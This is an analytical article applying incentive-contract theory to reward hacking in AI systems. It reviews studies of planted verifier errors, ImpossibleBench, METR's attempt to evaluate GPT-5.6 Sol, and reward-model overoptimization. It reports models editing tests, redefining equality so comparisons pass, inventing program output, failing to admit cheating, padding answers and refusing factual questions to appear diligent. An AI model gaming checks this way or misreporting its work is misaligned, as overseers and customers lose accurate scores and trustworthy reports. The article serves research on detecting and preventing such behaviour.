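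Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analysed pay based on something other than the principal's objective. Such contracts generally fail to give ideal incentives even when the agent is risk neutral, and how badly they fail depends on how the measure relates to the objective. A simple case shows how. Suppose one unit of honest effort adds 1 to both value and score, one unit of gaming adds $k$ to the score alone, and each activity costs the agent half its square. At a rate of $b$ per point, the agent supplies $b$ units of effort and $kb$ units of gaming. The two parties together gain

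$$b - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+k^2)\,b^2,$$

which is largest at $b = 1/(1+k^2)$. If gaming moves the score twice as much as honest effort does, the best rate is a fifth of what it would be without gaming, and so is the gain.

Weaker incentives help in this case because the agent divides its effort among all the activities. They don't help in the three-action example, where the agent chooses a single action and prefers the exploit to honest work at any rate of pay. Restricting what the agent may do helps in both cases. Holmström and Milgrom point out that such restrictions can substitute for rewarding performance, and that organisations rely on them when performance is hard to assess. If the customer in the example can raise the cost of the exploit from 0.2 to 0.75, say by locking the test files, a payment of 2.50 for any score above 0 is enough to induce honest work. The average payment then falls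 from 7.20 to 2.25.

### Is neglect of unmeasured qualities inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They conclude that reward hacking, in which a system scores highly without doing what its designers want, is a structural feature of any optimized agent and that better engineering could not fix it.

The argument begins with premises meant to be uncontroversial among alignment researchers. An output has $N$ qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and formatting, and the evaluation covers only $K < N$ of them. The agent responds to the evaluation and has limited resources to divide among the qualities.

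Their theorem also needs a stronger assumption, that the agent behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the qualities. Let $w_i$ be the principal's weight on quality $i$ and $r_i$ the evaluation's weight on it. The agent's own weight is $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$ if the evaluation covers the quality and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ if it doesn't, where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives behaviour. Dividing the agent's weight by the principal's gives the distortion index:

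$$D_i = \begin{cases} \lambda\,\dfrac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i,\\[2mm] 1-\lambda & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Unmeasured qualities all have the lowest possible index. If each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, the unmeasured ones get less effort than would be ideal.

In a simple example, the principal values three qualities equally, with a weight of 1 each. The evaluation covers two of them with a weight of 0.8 each, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is a third of the effort on each quality, but the agent spends 13% on the unmeasured one and 43% on each of the others.

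The example also contradicts Wang and Huang's claim that a measured quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The measured qualities here have an index of 0.9 and still get too much, because the agent shifts effort to them from the unmeasured quality. An index predicts over- or under-investment only in comparison with the other indices. Wang and Huang's claim that a higher index means more effort also holds only if the principal weights all qualities equally. Otherwise, an agent may still put most of its effort into a slightly neglected quality that has a large weight.

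The index could still be useful. Developers can calculate how sensitive a differentiable reward model is to each quality before they release a system, and ask experts how much each quality should matter. For instance, if human raters struggle to tell uncomfortable truths from pleasing errors, the reward model will put too much weight on pleasing users, and the index predicts flattery. Wang and Huang propose such a procedure but don't test it.

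Wang and Huang's argument that distortion is inevitable is weaker than it looks, because having fewer measurements than qualities doesn't by itself cause distortion. If an evaluator reported the principal's total value as a single number, $K$ would be 1, and an agent that maximized that number would do exactly what the principal wanted. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score leaves most directions in the space of qualities uncontrolled. This is true, but it does no harm if the score rises in the direction the principal cares about. Distortion comes from errors in the score, and their theorem assumes a particular error, that the score gives some qualities zero weight.

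The "as if" assumption is also much stronger than the assumption that the agent responds to evaluation. Wang and Huang give the usual economists' defense, that the agent need not literally maximize anything as long as its choices are consistent with maximization. They suggest checking this by varying token budgets and looking for inconsistent choices. But a policy in training changes in small steps and may stop far from any maximum. Trained models also may not put a stable weight on reward. In Malenfant's experiments, for instance, Claude Fable 5's willingness to give up reward depended heavily on the setting.

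The same effort can also improve more than one quality. Suppose careful reasoning improves both accuracy, which the evaluation covers, and coherence, which it doesn't. A large enough reward for accuracy makes the agent reason more carefully than is ideal, which also raises coherence above its ideal level. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken the distortion but say under-investment persists unless the link is perfect. Their claim can be true of effort without being true of quality. If coherence also depends slightly on proofreading, the agent will neglect proofreading, but coherence will still end up above its ideal level.

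Wang and Huang also assume that with $T$ tools there are at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ qualities to evaluate, because some fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If a tenth of the pairs interact and evaluators can check three qualities per tool, they can check every quality with 10 tools, half of them with 100, and 6% with 1,000. This is a good reason to expect evaluation to fall behind as agents gain tools, but the count doesn't account for how much each quality matters. The claim that distortion grows with the share left unmeasured also doesn't follow from the theorem they cite for it. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate, though they say they haven't proved this.

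### Errors planted in a verifier

The theory leaves open whether training finds exploits. Rad and colleagues showed that a verifier with a positive Youden's index only slows training, but they assumed random errors, which a model can't learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) replaced these with errors that follow a rule. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and planted errors in the checker. The models got about 20% of answers right at the start of training.

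| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, correct after training | OLMo3-7B, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

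Random checking errors and correct answers marked wrong mostly delayed learning. Even when the checker failed every correct answer in English, the models found ways to pass. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words that fooled the language detector.

Wrongly passed answers did more damage. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every wrong answer passed after about 50 steps, so almost all the rewards were equal and learning plateaued. The word "python" caused a collapse because, besides inserting the word, the models wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly.

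Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, their term for the average advantage that outputs containing a trigger would earn from an accurate checker. It is positive when outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They trained a separate model on each of about 60 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive one tended to cause plateaus. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded away. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's outputs, and rewarding it left accuracy at 2% because the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, and the model trained with it reached 89% accuracy.

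The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of tolerated wrong answers by accepting only those on one side of the truth. The checker then passed strictly fewer wrong answers, yet training went worse, apparently because the models learned to over- or underestimate. The initial error rate describes only the outputs a model produces before training, and training changes those outputs.

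Whether a model learns an exploit also depends on how reliably the exploit works. When the word "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't learn the exploit, and training was nearly as good as with an accurate checker. This fits the three-action example, since a model that can do the sums gains more from doing them than from a 50% chance of a false pass. Using an accurate checker on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger but also learned to do the sums.

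### Errors in a real test suite

Zhang's comparison of test suites for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, points the other way. The original tests gave many false rewards, but the gap on new tasks was only 0.20 points. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, so it is harder to dismiss the small gap as the result of choosing convenient statistics.

Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model. Among the programs that passed a task's original tests, the share that failed the larger suite was the task's "leakiness". Zhang found leaks in 77 of the 250 training tasks. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Leakiness before training and false rewards during training had a rank correlation of 0.80, and the pattern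 also appeared in two other model families. A small audit can therefore identify which tests to repair, and repairing the worst 18 would remove about half of the false rewards.

The audit didn't reliably predict harm. On new tasks with leaky tests, one family did 1.6 points worse after training on the original tests, but another did about 1.4 points better. Zhang also extended training to 800 steps in two of the families and found no growth in the share of groups where every pass was false. The evidence from one of those families is weak, since the experiment would have missed a four-point rise more than half the time.

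The overall result is also less reassuring because the models learned little. Both versions of the main model improved by only about 2 points on new tasks. The upper limit on the loss from using the original tests is about 0.75 points, around a third of that improvement.

Several differences could explain why planted errors did so much more damage than natural ones:

| | Egashira and colleagues | Zhang |
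|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| Length of training | Up to 500 steps | 400 steps, 800 in the follow-up |
| Outputs per step | 256 | About 16 |
| Problems | New sums at every step | The same 250 programming tasks |
| Kind of error | One rule that works on every problem | Separate gaps in the tests for particular tasks |

The kind of error is probably the main reason for the difference. A model that learns to write "Certainly" can use it on every problem, so each of the roughly 32,000 problems in a full run reinforces the same habit. A gap in the tests for one MBPP task rewards a particular wrong program, which doesn't help with other tasks. Zhang's figures imply that a 400-step run returned to each task only about three times, which gave the model little chance to learn 77 separate tricks. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference,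 because Egashira and colleagues found plateaus and collapse in models nearly as small as Zhang's.

The most worrying exploits in practice look more like the planted ones. For example, editing the tests or overriding how a program compares values can work on almost any coding task.

### Tests that only a shortcut can pass

It is usually hard to tell from a pass whether a model took a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by taking coding tasks from two benchmarks and altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. Models are told to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. Honest work therefore always fails, and every pass is evidence of a shortcut.

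GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-Bench tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, single-file problems, it passed 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong value. Claude models that took shortcuts mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as redefining equality so every comparison returned true, or counting calls to a function so the same input could give different outputs.

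These rates come from tasks that models can't pass honestly, and they would be lower on ordinary tasks. But real benchmarks contain some broken tests, so cheating can raise ordinary scores too. If a tenth of the tests are broken, an honest agent that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 72%. An equally able agent that also passes 76% of the broken tests by cheating scores nearly 80%.

How often models take shortcuts also depends heavily on the instructions and the options available. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 took shortcuts 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and report flawed tests. On the SWE-Bench version, letting models end a task by flagging it for a human cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful shortcuts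 but also made models worse at solving tasks honestly. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but didn't block the other methods. Like the locked files in the earlier example, such changes make the exploit harder instead of changing the reward.

Newer models have continued to take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, gives rates on a set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview took shortcuts 37.5% of the time, or 20% when the prompt discouraged it. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. (The problems aren't the same as those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the two sets of figures can't show a trend.)

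The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the longest task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, but the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

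Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently admit attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* found that models that cheat more on long tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions. This could reflect one tendency behind both behaviors or the priorities of each developer.

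A separate monitor that reads the records of each attempt does better. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, language models used this way caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-Bench ones. Even partial detection can help a customer a lot. In the three-action example, suppose a monitor cancels payment when it catches an exploit and never flags honest work. Paying 2.50 for any score above 0 is then enough if the monitor catches at least 28% of exploits. The original contract, which paid only for a score of 2, would work again if the monitor caught at least 80%. Using such a monitor in training is riskier, because its verdict becomes part of the score and training then reinforces whichever exploits the monitor misses.

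## Scores from learned reward models

The checkers in the last two sections mostly marked outputs pass or fail. A learned reward model instead gives a continuous score. Best-of-N and training both select for the highest scores, so it is important to know what those scores indicate.

Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual way to fit a reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two outputs for the same prompt, and the developers assume that they prefer output A to output B with probability

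$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. An output that scores 1 point higher should then win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The people who compare outputs usually don't see how a model produced them, so effort affects the score only through what shows in the output.

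### Score and optimization pressure

A high score is reliable evidence of a good output only if the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds for quality, meaning that the ratio of a score's frequency among good outputs to its frequency among poor ones rises with the score. This condition can fail, even though the corresponding condition for optimization pressure, which compares a score's frequency under strong and weak optimization, holds automatically.

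Exponential tilting is the simplest model of optimization pressure. It multiplies the probability of each output $y$ by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the result is the optimal policy under a KL penalty from an earlier section. For two strengths $\lambda < \lambda'$,

$$\frac{\pi_{\lambda'}(y)}{\pi_{\lambda}(y)} = \text{constant} \times e^{(\lambda'-\lambda)\,r(y)},$$

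which rises with the score. Best-of-N works the same way. If $u$ is an output's score quantile (0.9 means that it outscores 90% of outputs), the selected output has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the ratio between two sample sizes $N < N'$ is proportional to $u^{N'-N}$. Neither calculation involves quality.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this condition to study what happens to true quality as pressure grows. Their theorem says that if the strict condition holds for the score, expected true quality either always moves in one direction or turns exactly once. That leaves four cases:

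- Quality keeps improving.
- Quality improves and then declines, which they call reward hacking.
- Quality declines and then improves, which they call reward grokking.
- Quality declines from the start.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.31 before optimization. When the proxy score overrates two rare, bad outputs, selecting the highest-scoring sample at first raises the average true reward to about 0.68. Stronger selection then picks the more overrated of the two almost every time, and the average falls towards 0.10. When the proxy instead overrates the most common output, the average true reward falls from the start.

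Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose the average quality of outputs at score quantile $u$ is $u - 1.776u^2 + 0.924u^3$. Best-of-N then gives an average quality of 0.139 for one sample, 0.148 for two, 0.140 for ten and nearly 0.148 for very many, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with the amount of pressure. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that holds for best-of-N, in which average quality changes direction no more often as N grows than it does as the score rises. The original conclusion therefore holds for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

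The error matters for the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues built on the theorem. The method uses a sample of outputs with known true quality to search for the amount of pressure at which quality stops changing. Under tilting, quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and quality among the tilted policy's outputs, so the method searches for the point where this covariance is zero. This finds the best setting if quality has a single peak, but the search could stop at a trough if quality turns several times. In their experiments with small reward models, the method found the peak when quality rose and then fell.

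### When a high score means high quality

Suppose outputs are either good, with a quality of 1, or poor, with a quality of 0, and the score equals quality plus an error that has the same density $g$ for both. A good output gets a score of $s$ when its error is $s-1$, and a poor one when its error is $s$. The likelihood ratio for quality is therefore

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{g(s-1)}{g(s)}.$$

This is the earlier model of effort plus noise, with quality in place of effort, so the ratio never falls for any gap in quality exactly when the error density is log-concave. What happens at very high scores depends on the tail of the error:

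- For Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ratio is $\exp[(2s-1)/(2\sigma^2)]$, which rises without limit.
- For Laplace error, whose density falls in proportion to $e^{-|\varepsilon|/b}$, the ratio stays at $e^{1/b}$ for every score above 1.
- For Student-t error with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, the ratio is $\left[\frac{\nu+s^2}{\nu+(s-1)^2}\right]^{(\nu+1)/2}$, which rises, peaks and returns to 1.

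An extremely high score requires a large error whether the output is good or poor, but the error needed is smaller by 1 if the output is good. With Gaussian error, the likelihood ratio of good to poor output keeps rising with the score. With Laplace error, the ratio is constant at high scores. With Student-t error, it falls toward 1, so extremely high scores barely distinguish good output from poor. The Cauchy noise in the earlier example is the case of one degree of freedom. With three degrees of freedom, the ratio peaks at 3.1 for a score of about 2.3 and falls to 1.5 for a score of 10.

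The error may also depend on quality. Suppose scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for good outputs and 2 for poor ones. These are the same two distributions as in the earlier example of effort that makes work more consistent. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln \Lambda(s) = \frac{s^2}{8} - \frac{(s-1)^2}{2} + \ln 2.$$

The terms in $s^2$ add up to $-\tfrac{3}{8}s^2$. The advantage in average quality adds only a term proportional to $s$, which the squared term outweighs at high scores, so the ratio falls towards zero. Nearly all the highest scores therefore go to poor outputs, even though good outputs score higher on average.

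If half of all outputs are good, best-of-N selects a good one this often:

| Error in the score | 1 sample | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 50% | 69% | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Laplace | 50% | 67% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 50% | 66% | 72% | 66% | 58% | 50% |
| Gaussian, twice as wide for poor outputs | 50% | 59% | 47% | 11% | under 1% | 0% |

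The errors have a scale of 1, except those for poor outputs in the last row. In that row, a good output still outscores a poor one 67% of the time, so the reward model would look mediocre but useful in a test that compared random pairs.

Gui and colleagues prove the limits for any bounded measure of quality. In their simulations with heavy-tailed error, a score that correlates better with quality delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. With one very heavy-tailed error distribution, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32.

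### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the tail of the error matters for training with a KL penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying as close as desired to the reference model and producing outputs no better than that model's.

For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. Under the reference model, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a million outputs. A policy that produces such errors once in a thousand outputs increases the average score by about 2, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006. A policy could get the same increase from errors above a million with an even smaller divergence. If the error is instead Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, increasing its average by 2 requires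 a divergence of at least 2.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues count Laplace error as light-tailed. It produces a plateau in the table because quality there can't exceed 1.)

They then checked two open reward models. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normal on text written by a Llama model. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores, on text that the Llama model would almost never write. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, although scores alone can't prove it. The researchers also thought that the errors probably depended on quality, and later evidence supports this. In Gui and colleagues' tests on code, the same Starling model was among the worst, and its highest scores went disproportionately to incorrect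 programs.

### How best-of-N uses the top of the scale

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at score quantile $u$. The expected quality of the output that best-of-N selects is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so stretching or compressing the score scale doesn't change which sample it selects. Increasing N makes the selected sample more likely to have a high score. With 64 samples, the selected one has about a 47% chance of being in the top 1% of the score distribution.

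One more sample changes the expected quality by

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the first N outputs all rank below $u$ and the next one ranks above it. It is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, so the effect of an eleventh sample depends mostly on how quality changes around the 91st percentile of scores. If quality never falls as the score rises, the integral can't be negative, and extra samples never lower expected quality. If quality collapses only in the top 0.1% of scores, the chance that at least one sample lands in that region is 1% with ten samples and 63% with a thousand.

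Gui and colleagues therefore propose a tail statistic, the average quality of outputs above some score quantile $\tau$ minus the average quality of all outputs:

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \text{average quality}\big)\,du.$$

A negative value means the highest-scoring outputs are worse than outputs chosen at random. When each output is either right or wrong, it also means that wrong outputs are more likely than right ones to score in this top range.

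### Failures on real answers

Gui and colleagues computed the statistic for 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, giving 65 model-task pairs. The public dataset contained 32 answers to each prompt, from Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with the accuracy of all 32.

The statistic was negative for six pairs, all of them on the Python tasks of MBPP+. It was positive on mathematics, science questions, general knowledge and following instructions. The failures were sometimes large:

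| Reward model | Chance of ranking a correct program above an incorrect one | Top four minus average (percentage points) | Best N | Loss from using 32 samples instead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
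| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

The Eurus model was the only one with a statistically clear rise and then fall in quality. For four of the other models, choosing at random beat any amount of selection. The incorrect programs near the top looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often came with a description of the function and a prose explanation.

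Whether a high score is evidence of a better answer also depends on which model wrote the answer. The four programs that the Eurus reward model scored highest were 13 percentage points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The reward models and the models they scored are mostly from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how often current reward models fail.

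Presentation can have a similar effect. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, and then changed only the text they gave to the reward models. The most striking results came from a Tulu 3 reward model:

| What the reward model sees | Top 1% minus average (percentage points) | Best N | Loss from using 256 samples instead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
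| Question and answer | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Answer alone | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
| Wrong question and answer | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |

Only the loss of 6.0 points is statistically reliable. Hiding the question does not seem to explain it, because the placeholder also hid the question and did little harm. The loss may have occurred because the answer, when it appeared alone, took the user's place in the conversation instead of the assistant's. A Skywork model based on Qwen3-4B did not show this failure with answers alone.

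### Capping the number of samples

A developer who finds a negative tail can draw fewer samples. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 pairs in half. They used one half to compute the tail statistic and, if it was negative, to choose a cap on the number of samples. They measured the benefit on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Across all pairs, the rule improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using 32 samples. On the six pairs with negative tails, the average gain was 9.2 points. A softer method that picks high-ranked answers more often, without always taking the top one, gained almost as much.

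The tail statistic predicted well where a cap would help. A cap gave a reliable gain in only nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on code. When a test with such a gain was paired with one without, the statistic was worse for the test with the gain 98% of the time. But ordinary rank accuracy, the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, was worse for that test 97% of the time, and the data can't show which of the two predicts better.

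In theory rank accuracy can miss a bad tail, as it does in the example with wider errors for poor outputs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, best-of-N failed even though rank accuracy was 83%. In the real data, though, the reward models with bad tails also ranked programs badly overall, with accuracies between 39% and 54%. A developer who had measured rank accuracy on code would already have had good reason not to use them. The tail statistic's main advantage is that it helps to show how many samples are too many. (How spread out the highest scores were predicted failures worse than chance did, which makes sense because it contains no information about correctness.)

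### Overoptimization in trained policies

Best-of-N can select only from outputs the original model might write. Training changes the model, so it can move scores into ranges that a sample of the original model's outputs hardly covers.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the data for the proxy reward models and also measured true quality. Proxy scores kept rising as optimization continued, while gold scores rose, levelled off and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they described the gain in gold score by

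$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. (Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data.) The gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so raising $\alpha/\beta$ by 1 lets training go about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence before quality declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

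More preference data pushes the peak out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. They trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, that 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. The formula fits well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits about equally well. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-N and an approximation to tilting, so they leave open whether trained policies follow the same law.

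Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small Qwen and Llama proxy reward models, in all four combinations. They measured true quality with a gold score from two larger reward models. After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. In one run, this share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

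True quality mostly levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, and quality fell further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. They measured true quality with a pair of learned "gold" reward models that also labelled the proxies' training data, so the measurements would miss any errors that the gold models and the proxies share. Separate language-model judges agreed with the gold scores on about 86% of comparisons.

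Other recent experiments found steeper declines. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) examines rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an output should meet. In a medical experiment, the true score on a different set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score dropped 22 percentage points from its peak.

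Updating the reward model during training may not prevent this. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update brought a numerical reward model back into agreement with an expert model's scores, but the policy over-optimized it again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more robust.

A reward model's good performance on a fixed test can also disappear when a policy trains against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. On validation tests, they consistently beat models that only give a score, but their advantage shrinks, and often reverses, during such training.

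Wang and colleagues found that training exploited a reward model's bias toward formatting, even though best-of-N selection did not. They removed formatting such as headings and lists from outputs and scored them again. When a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain by the end of training, compared with none under best-of-N with up to 256 samples. Checking the tail of the original model's scores could therefore have missed the problem. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, similarly found that outputs that exploit the reward model are outliers compared with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

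### Quality and effort

Even a reward model that tracked quality perfectly might reveal little about effort. Suppose effort affects the score only by making good outputs more likely, and let $a_{\text{high}}$ and $a_{\text{low}}$ be the chances of a good output under high and low effort. The likelihood ratio for effort is then

$$\frac{1-a_{\text{high}} + a_{\text{high}}\Lambda(s)}{1-a_{\text{low}} + a_{\text{low}}\Lambda(s)}.$$

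If effort helps, this ratio rises whenever $\Lambda(s)$ does, so a score that satisfies the condition for quality also satisfies it for effort. But the ratio cannot exceed $a_{\text{high}}/a_{\text{low}}$, however high the score.

If a capable model produces a good output 90% of the time with little effort and 95% of the time with a lot, a score can raise the odds of high effort by a factor of at most about 1.06. A principal who starts at even odds would end up at most about 51% confident that effort was high. A very low score would be more informative, because it could halve the odds.

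The formula no longer applies if a reward model responds directly to visible signs of effort. Wang and colleagues trained policies against two proxies, neither of which could verify facts. The Qwen proxy was biased towards confident details, while the Llama proxy was biased towards what the researchers call "displays of diligence", such as explaining how to look up an answer.

| Policy | Reward model in training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
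|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

After training against the Llama proxy, both policies invented far less, but mostly because they stopped answering. The proxy rewarded the appearance of careful work, and the Llama policy ended up giving almost no correct answers.

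Length can mislead in the same way. A Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy went from 218 to 847 tokens per response, and a customer who measured effort in tokens would count that as nearly four times the effort. Across the four combinations, differences in length were associated with 14% to 30% of the unsupported gain. Longer responses had slightly higher gold scores for Qwen policies but lower ones for Llama policies, which Wang and colleagues suspect were padding their answers.

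## Whether the condition can be checked

Economists use the monotone likelihood ratio condition mainly where effort is hidden, so they lack the data to test it. In *Testing for the Monotone Likelihood Ratio Assumption*, Roosen and Hennessy (2003) found no earlier empirical test of whether the condition was plausible, and noted that the data typically exist only where the condition isn't needed. AI is partly an exception, because a developer can often set a model's effort directly and record the rewards.

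### What a check needs

Checking the condition requires a list of the actions open to the agent, an order on those actions, and samples of the reward under each one. The reward distributions must also stay the same for as long as anyone relies on the result.

Listing the possible actions is the hardest part. A company that sells AI services can list its own models and token budgets, but its customers can list only the models it advertises. A model in training can write any text, so the developer has to group outputs into kinds, such as careless work, careful work and known exploits. Testers can't deliberately sample an exploit that nobody has thought of. In the earlier three-action example, a tester who sampled only idling and honest work would never learn that the exploit breaks the condition, however many outputs they drew. Sampling the model's ordinary outputs can reveal unknown exploits,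 but only fairly common ones. If a model uses an exploit once in 10,000 outputs, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 3,000 outputs contains no example.

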